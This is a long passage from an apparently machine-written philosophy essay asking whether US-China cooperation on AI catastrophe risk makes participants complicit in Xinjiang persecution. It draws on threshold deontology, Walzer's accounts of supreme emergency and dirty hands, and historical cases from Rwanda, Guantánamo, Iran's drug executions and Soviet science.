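The rest of the objection is more serious, because a deontologist should be able to explain why numbers matter above the threshold if they don't matter below it. The best answer may be that they always matter, but that an innocent person's claim not to be tortured is strong enough to outweigh a great many lives. This makes the threshold less mysterious, but it also makes the theory look like ordinary weighing in which one claim counts for a great deal. Cook, in a thesis defending thresholds, responds both to the charge that they are arbitrary and to the suspicion that the theory is not really deontology. Cook also notes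 that an absolutist has to let a catastrophe happen whenever breaking the rule is the only way to prevent it, and some absolutists accept this.

If extinction is otherwise certain, the threshold hardly matters, because eight billion deaths exceed any number a threshold deontologist is likely to choose. A threshold higher than the world's population would amount to an absolute ban, unless future people counted towards it. A threshold deontologist and a consequentialist would therefore both hand over the 100 exiles in the imaginary case. They start to disagree when the agreement offers only a small chance of preventing extinction.

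### Small chances

Suppose that handing over the exiles would lower the risk of extinction by only 1 in 100,000, the invented figure from the earlier example. A threshold deontologist could count the expected lives saved. There are 80,000, which exceeds a threshold of 1,000 or 10,000 but not one of a million. Or she could ask whether the handover is likely to save anyone. It would almost certainly ruin the lives of 100 people, and it would have a 99,999 in 100,000 chance of making no difference to whether humanity survives. Moore's principle, as Alexander states it, concerns people whom the act *can* save, which doesn't settle how likely the rescue has to be.

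Counting expected lives would make the prohibition very weak, because an official could meet almost any threshold by making up a probability. People who take the prohibition seriously should therefore require good evidence that breaking it has a substantial chance of working. They will disagree about how large a chance is substantial. Many would accept the handover if it had an even chance of preventing extinction, and few would if the chance were 1 in 100,000.

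Uncertainty also causes trouble for people who allow no exceptions. In *Absolutist Moral Theories and Uncertainty* (2006), Frank Jackson and Michael Smith imagine a skier who is about to set off an avalanche that will kill ten people. The only way to save them is to shoot him. An absolute rule against killing the innocent forbids this unless he is trying to commit murder, and nobody knows for sure whether he means to cause the avalanche.

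If the rule forbids any act with the slightest chance of killing an innocent person, it forbids far too much. An absolutist might instead permit the shot when the chance that the skier is innocent is below some limit, say 10 percent. Now suppose there are two skiers, each threatening a different group of ten people, and each with a 6 percent chance of being innocent. Shooting either of them is permissible. But the chance that at least one is innocent is:

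1 − 0.94² = 0.116

This is about 12 percent, so the absolutist has to forbid shooting both while permitting each shot on its own. Tarsney adds, in *Moral Uncertainty for Deontologists*, that such a limit on probability seems arbitrary. Alexander makes the same complaint about limits set in numbers of lives.

The complicity objection faces the same difficulty if it rests on an absolute rule against contributing to persecution. Almost any contact with China has some chance of helping its police, so a rule that tolerated no risk would forbid selling textbooks there. Suppose the objector instead allows projects with less than a 5 percent chance of contributing to persecution, and a university is considering 20 independent projects with a 4 percent chance each. Each project would be acceptable, but the programme as a whole would exceed the limit, because the chance that at least one project contributes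 is 1 − 0.96²⁰, or about 56 percent.

An absolutist can avoid some of this by applying the rule only to what people intend, as Catholic moralists do when they forbid all formal cooperation. A hotline official doesn't intend any detention, so the small chance of causing one can be weighed against the benefits. This doesn't help with the handover, because the official who puts an exile on the plane intends to deliver him to the police.

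### Supreme emergency

In *Just and Unjust Wars* (1977), Michael Walzer argued that a government may override the ban on attacking civilians only in a "supreme emergency", a phrase he took from Churchill. He didn't set a numerical threshold, but he required the danger to be imminent and of an unusual and horrifying kind, which excludes ordinary defeat in war.

Walzer thought Britain met both conditions when it began bombing German cities. Nazi rule over Europe was an extreme evil, it seemed close, and Britain had few other ways to strike at Germany. He called the decision a wager of a definite crime against an immeasurable evil, so he did not require certainty that the bombing would work. But he thought even a reasonable chance of another way would have counted against it. Once the Soviet Union and the United States were in the war and the danger had receded, he thought the bombing was no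 longer excusable, and he condemned the later raids, including the one on Dresden.

Biggar objects that Walzer would set aside all moral constraints in an emergency. He sides with the Catholic moralists who hold that deliberately bombing civilians was wrong even in 1940. Walzer replied to this kind of criticism by insisting that the bombing was both immoral and defensible, a position he had first developed in an essay on dirty hands.

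Extinction through AI is clearly a more extreme danger than the one Walzer had in mind, but it is much less clear whether it is imminent. In 1940 the German army was on the French coast, whereas researchers who fear losing control of AI disagree about when it might happen and whether it will happen at all. Hinton's estimate of 10 to 20 percent is high enough to justify a great deal of effort, but it doesn't show how near the danger is.

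Someone could answer that imminence is the wrong condition for AI. Walzer needed it because a government that still has time usually has other options. With AI, the last chance to prevent a catastrophe might come well before the catastrophe, for instance when a company starts training a model it will later be unable to control. Waiting until the danger was visible could then mean waiting until nobody could stop it. A better condition would be that this is the last chance to act and the forbidden act is the only option left.

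A rotten agreement on AI still fails this version of the condition today. The two governments have agreed to a dialogue and an incident channel without any known demand for the return of exiles, and each can regulate its own companies whatever the other does. Even if Wong is right that humanity has "no choice but to come together", it doesn't follow that there is no choice about the terms. The hotline breaks no prohibition that Margalit or Moore defends, so it doesn't need an emergency to justify it.

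Emergencies can also last a long time. Walzer thought that nuclear weapons had made supreme emergency permanent. He reluctantly accepted the threat to destroy cities in response, but held that governments had to look for a way out. The risk from AI might also last for decades. If the risk alone were enough to suspend the ban on handing over dissidents, governments could ignore the ban for as long as the risk lasted.

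## If cooperating is right, does any wrong remain?

Suppose an American negotiator keeps quiet about Xinjiang to protect the AI talks, and this is the right choice overall. The detainees he could have spoken for might still have a complaint against him. Philosophers say someone has dirty hands when they do the right thing overall but commit a wrong in doing it. If this can happen, the complicity objection may be right that cooperating wrongs someone, even if it fails as a reason to refuse.

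### The ward boss and the bombs

The modern debate about "dirty hands" goes back to the American political theorist Michael Walzer, who took the phrase from a play by Jean-Paul Sartre. In the play, a Communist leader says his hands are dirty up to the elbows and asks whether anyone can govern innocently. In *Political Action* (1973), Walzer thought that nobody can, and used two imaginary politicians to explain why.

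Walzer's first example is an honest candidate who ought to win his election. To win, he must make a deal over the next four years of school construction contracts with a dishonest ward boss, a local politician who can deliver votes. He puts off his aides when they mention the deal and refuses even to work out how it would affect the campaign. If he is reluctant only because bargaining with such a man makes him feel unclean, Walzer finds his reluctance uninteresting. But he may have better reasons. His supporters may back him because they believe he doesn't make such deals, he may suspect that he wants the office more than the reforms, or he may simply think the deal is corrupt. Walzer hopes he will make the deal anyway, and wants the person who makes it to have these scruples.

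The other politician wins office by promising to end a colonial war. When he arrives in the colony's capital to negotiate, he must first decide whether to authorise the torture of a captured rebel leader. The man probably knows where the rebels have hidden bombs that will go off in apartment buildings within 24 hours. The politician believes that torture is always wrong, but he orders it to save the people in the buildings. Walzer thinks he has committed a moral crime, and that his willingness to admit it is the only evidence he can offer that he is still a good man.

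The ward boss case is closer to AI cooperation than the more famous torture case, because nobody on a US-China technical committee tortures anyone. If the American members do wrong, they do it by dealing with a wrongdoer and giving him something he shouldn't have.

What the candidate gives the ward boss matters a great deal. If the boss had asked only for a joint scheme to warn residents about floods, the candidate might still dislike sitting in a room with him, but Walzer sets that kind of feeling aside. A hotline for AI incidents is much like the flood scheme. The negotiator's promise of silence is more like the school contracts, because the harm falls on other people. So even on Walzer's account, cooperating with a persecuting government isn't dirty just because of who the partner is.

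### Machiavelli, Weber and Camus

Walzer found three models of how such a person should live with what he has done. He took the first from Niccolò Machiavelli, who taught that a good man must learn "how not to be good" if he wants to found or reform a state. If he succeeds, people praise him and forget his crimes. Machiavelli didn't claim the crimes were good, but he named no penalty for them and didn't describe how the man should feel.

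Walzer's second model comes from the sociologist Max Weber, whose politician is a tragic hero. He uses violence for good ends, knows that he is giving up his soul by doing so, and suffers for it from then on. Walzer admired the self-knowledge but distrusted the suffering, because the politician "himself fixes the price he pays" and nobody else can check whether he is a hypocrite.

The third model comes from Albert Camus's play *The Just Assassins*, in which Russian revolutionaries kill and then go willingly to their own execution. Walzer thought this extreme but preferred it to the other two, because it makes people ask what penalty would fit the crime. He compared it to civil disobedience, in which someone breaks a law for moral reasons and accepts the punishment. But there is usually nobody to punish a politician.

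Courts sometimes punish people for wrongs they committed for good reasons. *Dirty Hands Defended* (Eggert, 2023) uses the example of Wolfgang Daschner, the deputy police chief of Frankfurt. In 2002 he ordered his officers to threaten a kidnapper with torture to make him say where he was holding an 11-year-old boy. The kidnapper talked, but the boy was already dead. In 2004 a German court accepted that Daschner had been trying to save a life, but still convicted him and gave him a suspended fine. Another court later awarded the kidnapper 3,000 euros in compensation. A modern legal system is unlikely to come much closer to Camus's model.

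Some philosophers reject any penalty. Tamar Meisels, cited in Nick and de Wijze's survey of the debate, *50 Years of Dirty Hands* (2023), argues that it is simply wrong to punish an official for doing what we would have wanted her to do. Cristina Roadevin proposes a kind of forgiveness that expresses disapproval of the act while recognising the good it did.

No court will try a diplomat for keeping quiet about Xinjiang, so the negotiator could easily follow one of the first two models. He might enjoy the credit for a successful AI agreement, or he might lie awake thinking about the detainees and do nothing for them. On Camus's model he would have to ask what penalty he should accept, such as having to explain his silence at a public hearing.

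A negotiator can't leave the question to history either. Walzer discusses a view he found in the French philosopher Maurice Merleau-Ponty, that a terrible act is justified only if the hoped-for result follows. Walzer replies that history can't absolve anyone, although the victims perhaps could. With AI, if no catastrophe happens, people may never be able to tell whether the talks prevented one.

### Can one act be both right and wrong?

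Many philosophers thought Walzer had contradicted himself, and some teachers assigned his essay to first-year students as an example of incoherence. Stephen de Wijze, who has defended the idea of dirty hands for 30 years, sets out the charge as a logical argument in *Are ‘Dirty Hands’ Possible?* (de Wijze, 2022). If Beijing will talk only on condition of silence, the argument applies to the negotiator like this:

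1. He ought to secure the talks.
2. He ought to speak up about the detentions.
3. He can't do both.
4. If someone ought to do each of two things, he ought to do both.
5. If someone ought to do something, he can do it.

Steps 1, 2 and 4 imply that he ought to do both things. Step 5 then implies that he can do both, which contradicts step 3. Critics conclude that one of the two duties was never real.

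De Wijze argues that step 5 seems obvious only to people who already believe that nobody can be trapped into doing wrong, which is the point in dispute. He also cites studies by Wesley Buckwalter and John Turri, whose participants said that people still had obligations they were unable to fulfil. The studies are weak support, since people often use words like "obligation" loosely.

Step 4 is easier to give up. Someone who carelessly promises to meet two friends in different places at noon has a duty to each friend, but no duty to be in both places. Likewise, the negotiator can have two real duties, one outweighing the other, without an impossible third duty to fulfil both.

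The philosopher Kai Nielsen made a simpler objection. His *There is No Dilemma of Dirty Hands* (2007) discusses whether politicians who take horrible measures to avoid worse evils are guilty of moral crimes. In an earlier article with the same title, which de Wijze quotes, he argued that they are not. Someone who chooses the lesser evil does what he ought to do, everything considered, and so does no wrong, even if the act would be horribly wrong in normal circumstances. Calling him guilty only adds confusion to an already hard decision. On this view, the negotiator may be sad about the detainees but has no reason to feel guilty.

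Some consequentialists would still want someone who rightly cooperated to feel guilty, because guilt makes people slow to break good rules. Walzer objected that a person who believes his guilt is merely useful, and that he did nothing wrong, will probably stop feeling it. This is a good reason not to treat guilt as a convenient fiction, but it doesn't show that he really is guilty.

#### A wrong that leaves a debt

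Eggert gives the clearest answer by separating what someone should do from whether doing it wrongs anybody. Suppose a runaway trolley is about to kill five people, and a bystander can divert it onto a track where it will kill one. Eggert assumes that diverting it is permissible. The good of saving the five makes it permissible, and that has nothing to do with the one person's right not to be killed. He still has that right, and the bystander infringes it. Diverting the trolley is therefore permissible all things considered and still wrongs him, without contradiction.

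Someone who does the right thing may still owe something to the people she has wronged. In an example by the philosopher Joel Feinberg, a hiker caught in a blizzard breaks into a locked cabin and burns the furniture to keep warm. He does the right thing, but he still owes the owner for the furniture. Eggert thinks someone with dirty hands may similarly have to apologise and try to put right what she has done.

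A critic can say that the hiker's debt doesn't prove he wronged the owner, since it may simply be fair for the person who benefits to pay. Nielsen could accept this too, but the two views can still differ about who should get the money. Suppose the negotiator's government has a million dollars to spend, and buying malaria nets would do slightly more good than helping the families of people he failed to mention. A consequentialist should buy the nets. But if the government has wronged the families, they have a claim on the money that other people in need don't have. Most people would expect the hiker to pay the owner even if a charity could make better use of the cash, which is some evidence for Eggert's view.

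#### Tragic remorse

De Wijze gives more weight to emotion. He thinks none of the usual words describes how someone with dirty hands should feel. Regret is too weak, because a bystander can feel it, and ordinary remorse is too harsh, because it suggests that the act had no justification. In *Tragic-Remorse*, de Wijze (2005) therefore proposed a separate emotion for good people who justifiably do something that leaves a moral stain. They feel compromised and recognise the harm they did, but they don't regard themselves as bad people. According to Nick and de Wijze, people who feel tragic remorse also feel driven to justify themselves to the people concerned and repair the damage as far as possible.

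De Wijze uses the emotion as evidence that dirty hands exist. This is less convincing, because people often feel guilty about things that weren't their fault. Walzer gives the example of a firing squad in which some rifles hold blanks, so no soldier knows whether he killed anyone. If the execution is just, Walzer thinks it's good that the blanks ease the soldiers' guilt, because they have done nothing wrong. But if a soldier believes the prisoner is innocent and is comforted by the thought of a blank, he never took that belief seriously. So whether guilt is appropriate depends on whether the act wronged someone, and feeling guilty doesn't show that it did. An official who is comforted by the thought that nobody could ever trace an arrest to her committee is rather like the soldier who believes the prisoner is innocent.

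A right action can have bad effects without leaving any wrong behind. In one of de Wijze's examples, a parent breaks a promise to take a child to the park because someone is very ill. An ice cream or another trip can make up for that, but nothing similar can make up for threatening a suspect with torture. Months of arbitrary detention clearly belong with the threat of torture. But the hotline official doesn't detain anyone, and her slight contribution to Beijing's respectability may not wrong anyone in particular. She shouldn't be described as having dirty hands unless someone can say whom she has wronged.

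### Whose hands get dirty?

Walzer wrote mainly about politicians, because they claim to act for other people, rule over them and use violence. Giorgini (2023), in *Machiavellian Variations on Walzer*, stays closest to this focus, since he thinks the problem of dirty hands applies above all to politicians and that anyone who wants clean hands should stay out of politics. Eggert sees no reason to restrict the problem to politicians, since any job can bring duties into conflict. Walzer himself accepted that people can get dirty hands in private life, and other writers have applied the idea to lawyers, doctors, companies and aid agencies.

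This wider view seems right, but a person's job still matters. Walzer thought that politicians may have no right to keep their hands clean, but that other people probably have a right to avoid positions where they might be forced to do terrible things. A treasury secretary has a duty to protect the public from an AI catastrophe, while an academic whom both governments invite onto a committee usually has no such duty and can decline. If she accepts, she can't say that her office required it, and she needs to believe that her work will do some good. If it does, but also wrongs someone, her hands are as dirty as a minister's would be.

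Philosophers also disagree about whether refusing would keep anyone's hands clean. Walzer thinks that a politician who won't order the torture fails in his duty but keeps his hands clean. Christina Nick argues that once someone faces such a choice, they can no longer keep their hands clean, whatever they choose. If she is right, a minister who abandons useful AI talks to avoid complicity may wrong the people he was supposed to protect. This is plausible for a minister but much less so for the academic, who had not promised to protect anyone.

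Someone has dirty hands only if they act for moral reasons. Suppose an AI company shares monitoring software with a Chinese partner and says it wants to prevent a catastrophe. If it would have done the same for access to the Chinese market, this is ordinary complicity. An engineer at the company who sincerely believes in the safety work could have dirty hands even if her employer's motives are commercial.

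Chinese scientists may fit the account better than anyone. Someone in Beijing who wants to prevent a catastrophe may have to keep quiet about repression to do the work at all, and she could lose far more than a committee seat by speaking up. Demetris Tillyris has argued that philosophers have paid too much attention to dirty hands among the powerful and too little to people who live under oppressive governments.

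#### Citizens

The American negotiator also acts in the name of voters. Nick (2019) argues that leaders don't carry the responsibility alone, but philosophers differ about how citizens come to share it. Nick and de Wijze report that David Archard and Miriam Thalos regard leaders' actions as ultimately the citizens' own. De Wijze thinks that citizens who expect protection have implicitly consented to dirty measures, which makes them accessories with less responsibility than the leader. Nikolas Kirby argued in a 2023 paper that democratic authorisation keeps citizens' hands clean.

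De Wijze's view depends on a very broad notion of consent. Someone who expects the government to reduce the danger from AI has not agreed to everything it might do to achieve that, and she can hardly have agreed to a promise that officials kept secret. If the government announces the promise and voters don't object, the case that they share in the wrong becomes much stronger.

None of these accounts easily extends to citizens of China, whose government also negotiates in their name. They didn't elect it and can't safely object. Uyghurs in detention are among them, and it would be absurd to say they share responsibility for a bargain made at their expense.

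### What would the negotiator owe?

If the negotiator has wronged people, he should at least admit it publicly. Some philosophers disagree. Richard Bellamy argues that politicians with dirty hands should wear "clean gloves" to hide what they did, because public confidence in liberal democracy depends on ideals that real politics can't fully meet. But a government that hides what it did also prevents citizens from holding it to account, which is a second wrong. Nick (2022), in *Official apologies as reparations for dirty hands*, accepts that secrecy may be necessary for a long time, but thinks that the government must eventually disclose what it did.

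The negotiator's government has little reason to delay disclosing the promise. It could tell Congress that its AI delegation has agreed not to discuss Xinjiang, explain why, and say which other officials will keep raising the issue. This would not reveal anything about AI that either side needs to protect. If Beijing insisted on keeping the promise secret, Washington would learn that it was conceding more than it had thought.

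He should also avoid describing the partner as decent. Churchill avoided this at first. When he offered Moscow help in a 1941 broadcast, he said of his long opposition to communism, "I will unsay no word that I have spoken about it." But by February 1945 he was telling the House of Commons that he knew of no government that stood to its obligations more solidly than the Soviet one. That praise wasn't necessary for an alliance that depended on Soviet troops and British supplies. An American official can similarly call an AI channel useful without calling the Chinese government responsible or humane.

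The largest debt is to the victims, whom Nick thinks the debate has neglected. Most writers ask whether admitting dirty hands is good for democracy, and few ask what would help the people who suffered. Her example is a real case of dealing with wrongdoers. In June 1994, loyalist gunmen killed six Catholic men watching a football match in a bar in Loughinisland, Northern Ireland. The police promised the families to leave no stone unturned, but the case is still unsolved. In 2016 the Police Ombudsman, Michael Maguire, reported that there had been collusion, that one suspect was a police informant, and that a desire to protect informants might have undermined the investigation.

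Maguire acknowledged that informants had saved many lives during the conflict, so Nick suggests that the decision to protect one might be a case of dirty hands. It is doubtful that the decision was right, because nobody has shown that protecting this suspect saved anyone, and a police officer had also warned suspects that they were about to be arrested. But the case does show how secrecy harms victims, because the families waited 22 years for an official account. They had a claim to the truth, whatever the police gained from the informant.

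In the Xinjiang case, what someone owes should depend on what they did. If police used software from a joint project to find people, the partners who supplied it would owe those people a lot, perhaps including evidence for a future court and support for asylum claims. A negotiator who agreed to leave certain prisoners out of the AI talks could make sure other diplomats raised their names and tell the prisoners' relatives abroad what he had done. The hotline official probably owes only honesty about whom she works with.

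### When guilt becomes an excuse

The obvious danger is that people will think feeling bad atones for the wrong. De Wijze admits that politicians can use the idea of dirty hands as "moral cover" for terrible acts. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Problem of Dirty Hands* quotes a line from W. H. Auden's poem "Spain" about "the conscious acceptance of guilt in the necessary murder". George Orwell complained that only someone to whom murder was at most a word could have written that line, and Auden later changed it. Experiments on moral licensing suggest a similar danger, although the effect is uncertain and participants had usually done a good deed, not just felt guilty.

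Hall (2026), in *Seductions of Power*, argues that the theory is flattering as well as convenient, because it presents politicians who do wrong for the public's sake as martyrs who ruin themselves. Hall recalls Weber's warning that vanity makes politicians too ready to use power, because they enjoy feeling that they are steering history. He thinks a responsible politician would resist advice to commit a moral crime, and cites the political theorist Judith Shklar, who doubted that most acts governments call necessary really are.

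Hall is writing about violence, and an exchange of technical warnings doesn't call for the same resistance. But his point about vanity applies strongly to AI. Few roles are more flattering than helping to save humanity from extinction, and someone in that role may too easily believe that each concession to Beijing is necessary. They should have to show that the talks would fail without each one.

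Defenders of dirty hands reply, in a passage Hall quotes from Bernard Williams, that only politicians who recognise what is morally bad about such acts have much chance of avoiding them when they aren't necessary. This claim about how politicians behave is plausible, but nobody seems to have tested it. Nielsen's view carries its own risk, since an official who is sure she did no wrong may not look for anyone to compensate.

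Judging people by what they do for the victims, and giving their feelings very little weight, is the best protection against the excuse. Suppose one negotiator is tormented by his silence but never mentions a prisoner again, while another sleeps well and spends the next year getting three of them released. Prisoners and their families would have good reason to prefer the second. Weber's suffering hero can decide for himself what he must do to atone, but he can't decide for a prisoner's family whether he has done it.

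## What happened when earlier cooperation faced the same charge?

Aid workers, intelligence officials, police trainers, scientists and climate diplomats all faced accusations of complicity long before anyone proposed US-China talks on AI. Enough time has passed to see roughly what their cooperation achieved, how it harmed the victims, and whether those victims were better off when a participant left.

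### Feeding the organisers of a genocide

From April to July 1994, Hutu extremists in Rwanda directed the murder of between 800,000 and a million people, most of them from the Tutsi minority. A mainly Tutsi rebel army then won the war. The officials and soldiers responsible escaped across the borders and took hundreds of thousands of Hutu civilians with them, some under threat. *Rwandan Refugee Camps in Zaire and Tanzania 1994-1995* (Binet, 2026) uses internal papers and staff interviews from the medical charity Médecins Sans Frontières (MSF) to trace what MSF did next.

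In July cholera spread through the camps in eastern Zaire, now the Democratic Republic of Congo, and disease killed tens of thousands of refugees within weeks. MSF and other agencies brought the epidemic under control, the clearest benefit of the aid. At the end of September, MSF France still estimated the death rate around Goma at three to six people per 10,000 a day, several times the level at which aid workers usually declare an emergency.

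By then the old leaders were running the camps. In Tanzania, the UN refugee agency had hired former mayors as assistants at $24 a month, including some whom Tutsi survivors accused of playing an important part in the massacres. Its spokesperson said the former mayors were innocent until proven otherwise. The leaders drew up the lists of people entitled to food, greatly exaggerated the numbers and kept much of the food for themselves.

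Closer supervision only partly helped. In October, MSF France's coordinator near Ngara, Tanzania, reported no obvious large-scale theft, because international staff watched the food being handed to each family. But the leaders then taxed the families' food and the wages of refugees who worked for the agencies.

Tutsi in Rwanda were in danger because the killers were training recruits in the camps and openly meant to return and finish the genocide. Refugees who wanted to go home were in danger too. MSF's chronology of the same name (2025) records that in August militiamen attacked 200 people who were preparing to leave Kibumba. A month later, MSF France's board heard that violence was killing about five people a night in two of the Tanzanian camps. At Katale, in Zaire, militiamen attacked young refugees whom the UN had appointed to direct traffic. The aid agencies evacuated, and the militia's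 leaders announced, "We are in charge of the camp now."

In November the aid organisations in Zaire asked the UN Security Council for an international police force to separate the refugees from the killers, but didn't get one. MSF's national sections then disagreed about what to do. The French section left Zaire that month and Tanzania in December, saying that the medical emergency was over and that it would not legitimise the killers or strengthen them with supplies. Its coordinator in Tanzania, Fiona Terry, said that 2 to 4 percent of the refugees were malnourished, compared with about 7 percent of Tanzanians, according to The Moscow Times' *Charity Quits Camps*.

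The Belgian, Dutch and Spanish sections stayed because the refugees still needed care and the sections thought there was more they could try. The Belgians worked to reduce the leaders' control over the aid, while the Dutch collected evidence to press governments to act. The Belgian and Dutch sections saw no improvement and also decided in July 1995 to leave, ending their programmes at the end of the year.

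The French argument was much stronger in December than it would have been in July, when thousands of lives depended on treating cholera. By December, the same supplies were doing less for the refugees' health and strengthening the leaders at least as much. But nobody has shown that the French departure weakened the leaders. About 80 organisations were working around Goma, and most of them continued.

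In late 1996 the Rwandan army and Congolese rebels finally broke the leaders' control by attacking the camps in Zaire. Hundreds of thousands of refugees went home, while many others fled west into the forest, where the attackers killed large numbers of them.

### Uyghurs at Guantánamo

In August 2002 Richard Armitage, the deputy secretary of state, went to Beijing to explain the American case against Saddam Hussein. CBS News reports that during the visit he also announced that the United States would list the East Turkestan Islamic Movement, an obscure Uyghur group, as a terrorist organisation, as China had demanded. The next month, Chinese officials went to the American prison at Guantánamo Bay to question the Uyghurs there. Common Dreams' *Access to Uighurs* (2009) puts their number at 22. They had fled Xinjiang and ended up in Afghanistan and Pakistan, where they were captured during the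 American hunt for terrorists.

It is unclear what Washington gained. *Foreign Interrogators in Guantanamo Bay*, by the Center for Constitutional Rights, which represented detainees, calls the visit a diplomatic concession. If the aim was to win Chinese support on Iraq, there is little evidence that it worked. China voted that November for the Security Council resolution ordering Iraq to disarm, but so did all 14 other members, including Syria.

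The harm to the prisoners is clearer. The Center for Constitutional Rights reports that Chinese interrogators told several of them they would be killed or imprisoned if sent home, and told one that he was "lucky" to be in Guantánamo. They also told a prisoner that the Pentagon had passed on information he had given the Americans. *Three Uighurs Talk About Chinese Interrogation At Guantánamo* (Worthington, 2009) reproduces a statement to Congress in which Abu Bakker Qassim recalled that the Americans had promised to keep the men's identities confidential. Breaking that promise also put any relatives the men still had in Xinjiang at risk.

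Official confirmation came in May 2008, in a report by Glenn Fine, the Justice Department's inspector general. According to ABC News' *U.S. Soldiers Did 'Dirty Work' for Chinese Interrogators* (2008), the report alleged that American personnel softened up detainees at the request of Chinese intelligence officials, or let the Chinese do it themselves. Fox News' *Two Lawmakers Slam Bush for Holding Chinese Muslims at Guantanamo Bay* reports that Fine told Congress soldiers had woken the Uyghurs every 15 minutes before the interrogations. Some of the detail is second-hand, because Fine was investigating the FBI and relied on what its agents had reported, including a survey response quoted in HuffPost's *Uighurs*. But the agents had no obvious reason to invent it.

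In June 2008 a federal appeals court undermined the reason for holding the men when it ruled that the military had not shown that one of them, Huzaifa Parhat, was an enemy combatant. The court noted that he had offered substantial support for his claim that key assertions against him came from the Chinese government. If he was right, the United States had given that government access to the prisoners and also relied on its claims to justify holding them.

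The United States did refuse to send the men back to China. It resettled them in six other countries, though the last three men waited until the end of 2013.

In November 2020 the State Department announced that it had removed the East Turkestan Islamic Movement from its Terrorist Exclusion List, because there had been no credible evidence for more than a decade that the group still existed. The UN had also listed the group in September 2002, with US support, and the US could not cancel that listing alone.

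The original listing gave Beijing an American endorsement of its claim to be fighting terrorism in Xinjiang, though it didn't cause the mass detentions that began some 15 years later. The delisting came long after the camps had filled, and no account suggests that it freed anyone.

American soldiers took part directly in the interrogations by keeping prisoners awake so that Chinese officials could question them more easily. In Lepora and Goodin's terms, these soldiers look like joint wrongdoers rather than people who made a small contribution from a distance.

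### Drug police and executions in Iran

Iran lies between Europe's heroin users and Afghanistan, which for years grew most of the world's opium. European governments therefore had a reason to help Iran's police through the UN Office on Drugs and Crime (UNODC). *UN: Freeze funding of Iran counter-narcotics efforts* (IDPC, 2014), an appeal by rights groups, put UNODC's support for the anti-narcotics police at over $15 million. The support included trucks, body scanners, night-vision goggles and dogs. The projects were meant to increase seizures and improve the interception of smugglers, but their performance indicators also included an "increase of drug-related sentences", which in Iran could include death sentences.

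Human Rights Watch's *Iran: Donors Should Reassess Anti-Drug Funding* (2012) notes that, during one border project, the Iranian authorities arrested 16 Afghan children whom courts later sentenced to death for trafficking. Human Rights Watch used the case to show what kind of justice system the donors were helping. The case is stronger evidence for that point than for the claim that the donors' equipment caught the children.

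#### The donors leave

Denmark stopped paying in April 2013 (Iran Human Rights, 2013). Ireland and the United Kingdom also withdrew. France and Germany were still contributing in July 2015, according to research by the campaign group Reprieve that Death Penalty News (2015) reposted. Iran was then executing people at a historically high rate, and 69 percent of that year's executions had been for drug offences. So the first three withdrawals had no visible effect for at least two years.

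The funding shortage then grew. UNGASS on Drugs reproduces a 2016 report that UNODC's new programme in Iran, meant to provide about $20 million over five years, had received no money that year. The United Kingdom confirmed that it had stopped contributing, and Italy, Germany, Austria, Denmark, Ireland and Norway gave similar indications. In a version of the story saved by News Sniffer, a UNODC spokesperson replied that money had arrived in 2015 and that countries had pledged more for 2016. UNODC's *Funds and Partnerships* lists Germany, the Netherlands and Japan as donors for 2016 to 2019, so the European withdrawal was not complete.

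More than 70 members of Iran's parliament introduced a bill in December 2015 to end executions for drug offences. The version that became law in November 2017 kept the death penalty but raised the quantity of drugs needed for it. According to *Aiding Executions* (Provost, Snip and Bychawski, 2026), the threshold for heroin, cocaine and methamphetamine rose from 30 to 500 grams, but other summaries of the law put the new threshold at two kilograms or more. Counts in Iran Human Rights' *Executions for Drug-related Charges in 2025* (2026) show that drug-related executions fell immediately.

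| Period | Recorded executions for drug offences, per year |
|---|---|
| 2010–2017 | 403 |
| 2018–2020 | 26 |
| 2023 | about 470 |
| 2024 | about 500 |
| 2025 | 795 |

An Iranian lawmaker said that courts might have commuted as many as 6,000 death sentences under the new law. Iran Human Rights attributes the reform mainly to international pressure, above all European donors' refusal to fund more projects. The group had campaigned for that refusal, so it has an interest in crediting it. Some Iranian officials had also already admitted that executions didn't deter drug crime. But the timing fits the group's explanation, and the donors had asked for something that part of Iran's parliament also wanted. The donors' withdrawal probably helped change the law, though nobody can say how much.

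#### The reversal

Executions began to rise again in 2021, and the total for 2025 was about 30 times the yearly average for 2018 to 2020. Provost and colleagues use a higher count for 2025, at least 955, which they say was 79 percent of all confirmed drug executions worldwide. The monitoring groups count separately, and both figures are minimums because the Iranian government announces very few executions.

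Japan had by then become the main donor. Provost and colleagues found that it spent $9.8 million of its aid budget on drug control in Iran between 2015 and 2024, more than it spent there on water or basic education. Most of that, $8.3 million, was spent in 2022, partly on cargo inspection equipment for the port of Chabahar. UNODC also used Japanese money to supply the authorities with sniffer dogs and drug detectors.

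The rise had started before the large Japanese payment, so the payment can't explain it. Iran Human Rights thinks that the authorities want to frighten people out of protesting, and that executing poor defendants, many of them from the Baluch minority, does them little political harm. But Japan's money did remove some of the pressure from Europe's withdrawal. Harm Reduction International's *Aiding Executions* (2026) quotes 2011 guidance in which UNODC warned that it put itself in "a very vulnerable position" if it kept supporting police in a country that executes people for drug offences. In February 2025, UNODC's representative in Iran was still promising to look for more funds.

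It isn't clear whether executions for drug offences have fallen in 2026, because the figures don't separate them from other executions. Iran Human Rights' *At least 101 Executions in June* (2026) records at least 370 verified executions of all kinds in the first half of the year, and reports of over 400 more that the group couldn't verify. Another monitoring group, Hengaw, counted at least 689 by the end of October, according to bianet's *Hengaw* (2026). That is fewer than in 2025, when Iran executed four or five people a day, but war broke out in February and verification has been difficult.

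Iran Human Rights' *A Village of Graves* concludes that the law failed to bring a lasting reduction, and counts 2,132 drug executions from January 2018 to November 2025. That is about 270 a year, still a third below the old average of 403. At the old rate, Iran would have executed roughly 1,060 more people over the same period. If executions continue at the 2025 rate, that difference will disappear in less than three years.

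### Soviet science and Sakharov

The Soviet case is the closest to AI safety, because scientists had to decide whether to keep talking with Soviet colleagues about a danger to everyone while the Soviet government was persecuting other scientists. Yuri Orlov, a physicist, had founded a group in Moscow to monitor whether the Soviet Union kept its promises on human rights. In 1978 a court sentenced him to seven years in a labour camp and five in exile. Anatoly Shcharansky, a computer scientist and Jewish activist, got 13 years. In 1979 about 2,400 American scientists pledged to restrict their cooperation with the Soviet Union until the two men were free, and scientists in other countries later joined them.

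In January 1980 the Soviet authorities exiled Andrei Sakharov to the closed city of Gorky without charge or trial. Sakharov was a physicist who had helped build the Soviet hydrogen bomb and later became the authorities' best-known critic. The archive at sakharov.space describes a plan to watch his flat from the house across the street, post police around the clock and jam his radio. The Harvard Crimson's *Scientific Dissent* reports that 85 physicists at Harvard and MIT sent the Soviet Academy of Sciences a telegram warning that continuing the exile would seriously damage scientific exchanges.

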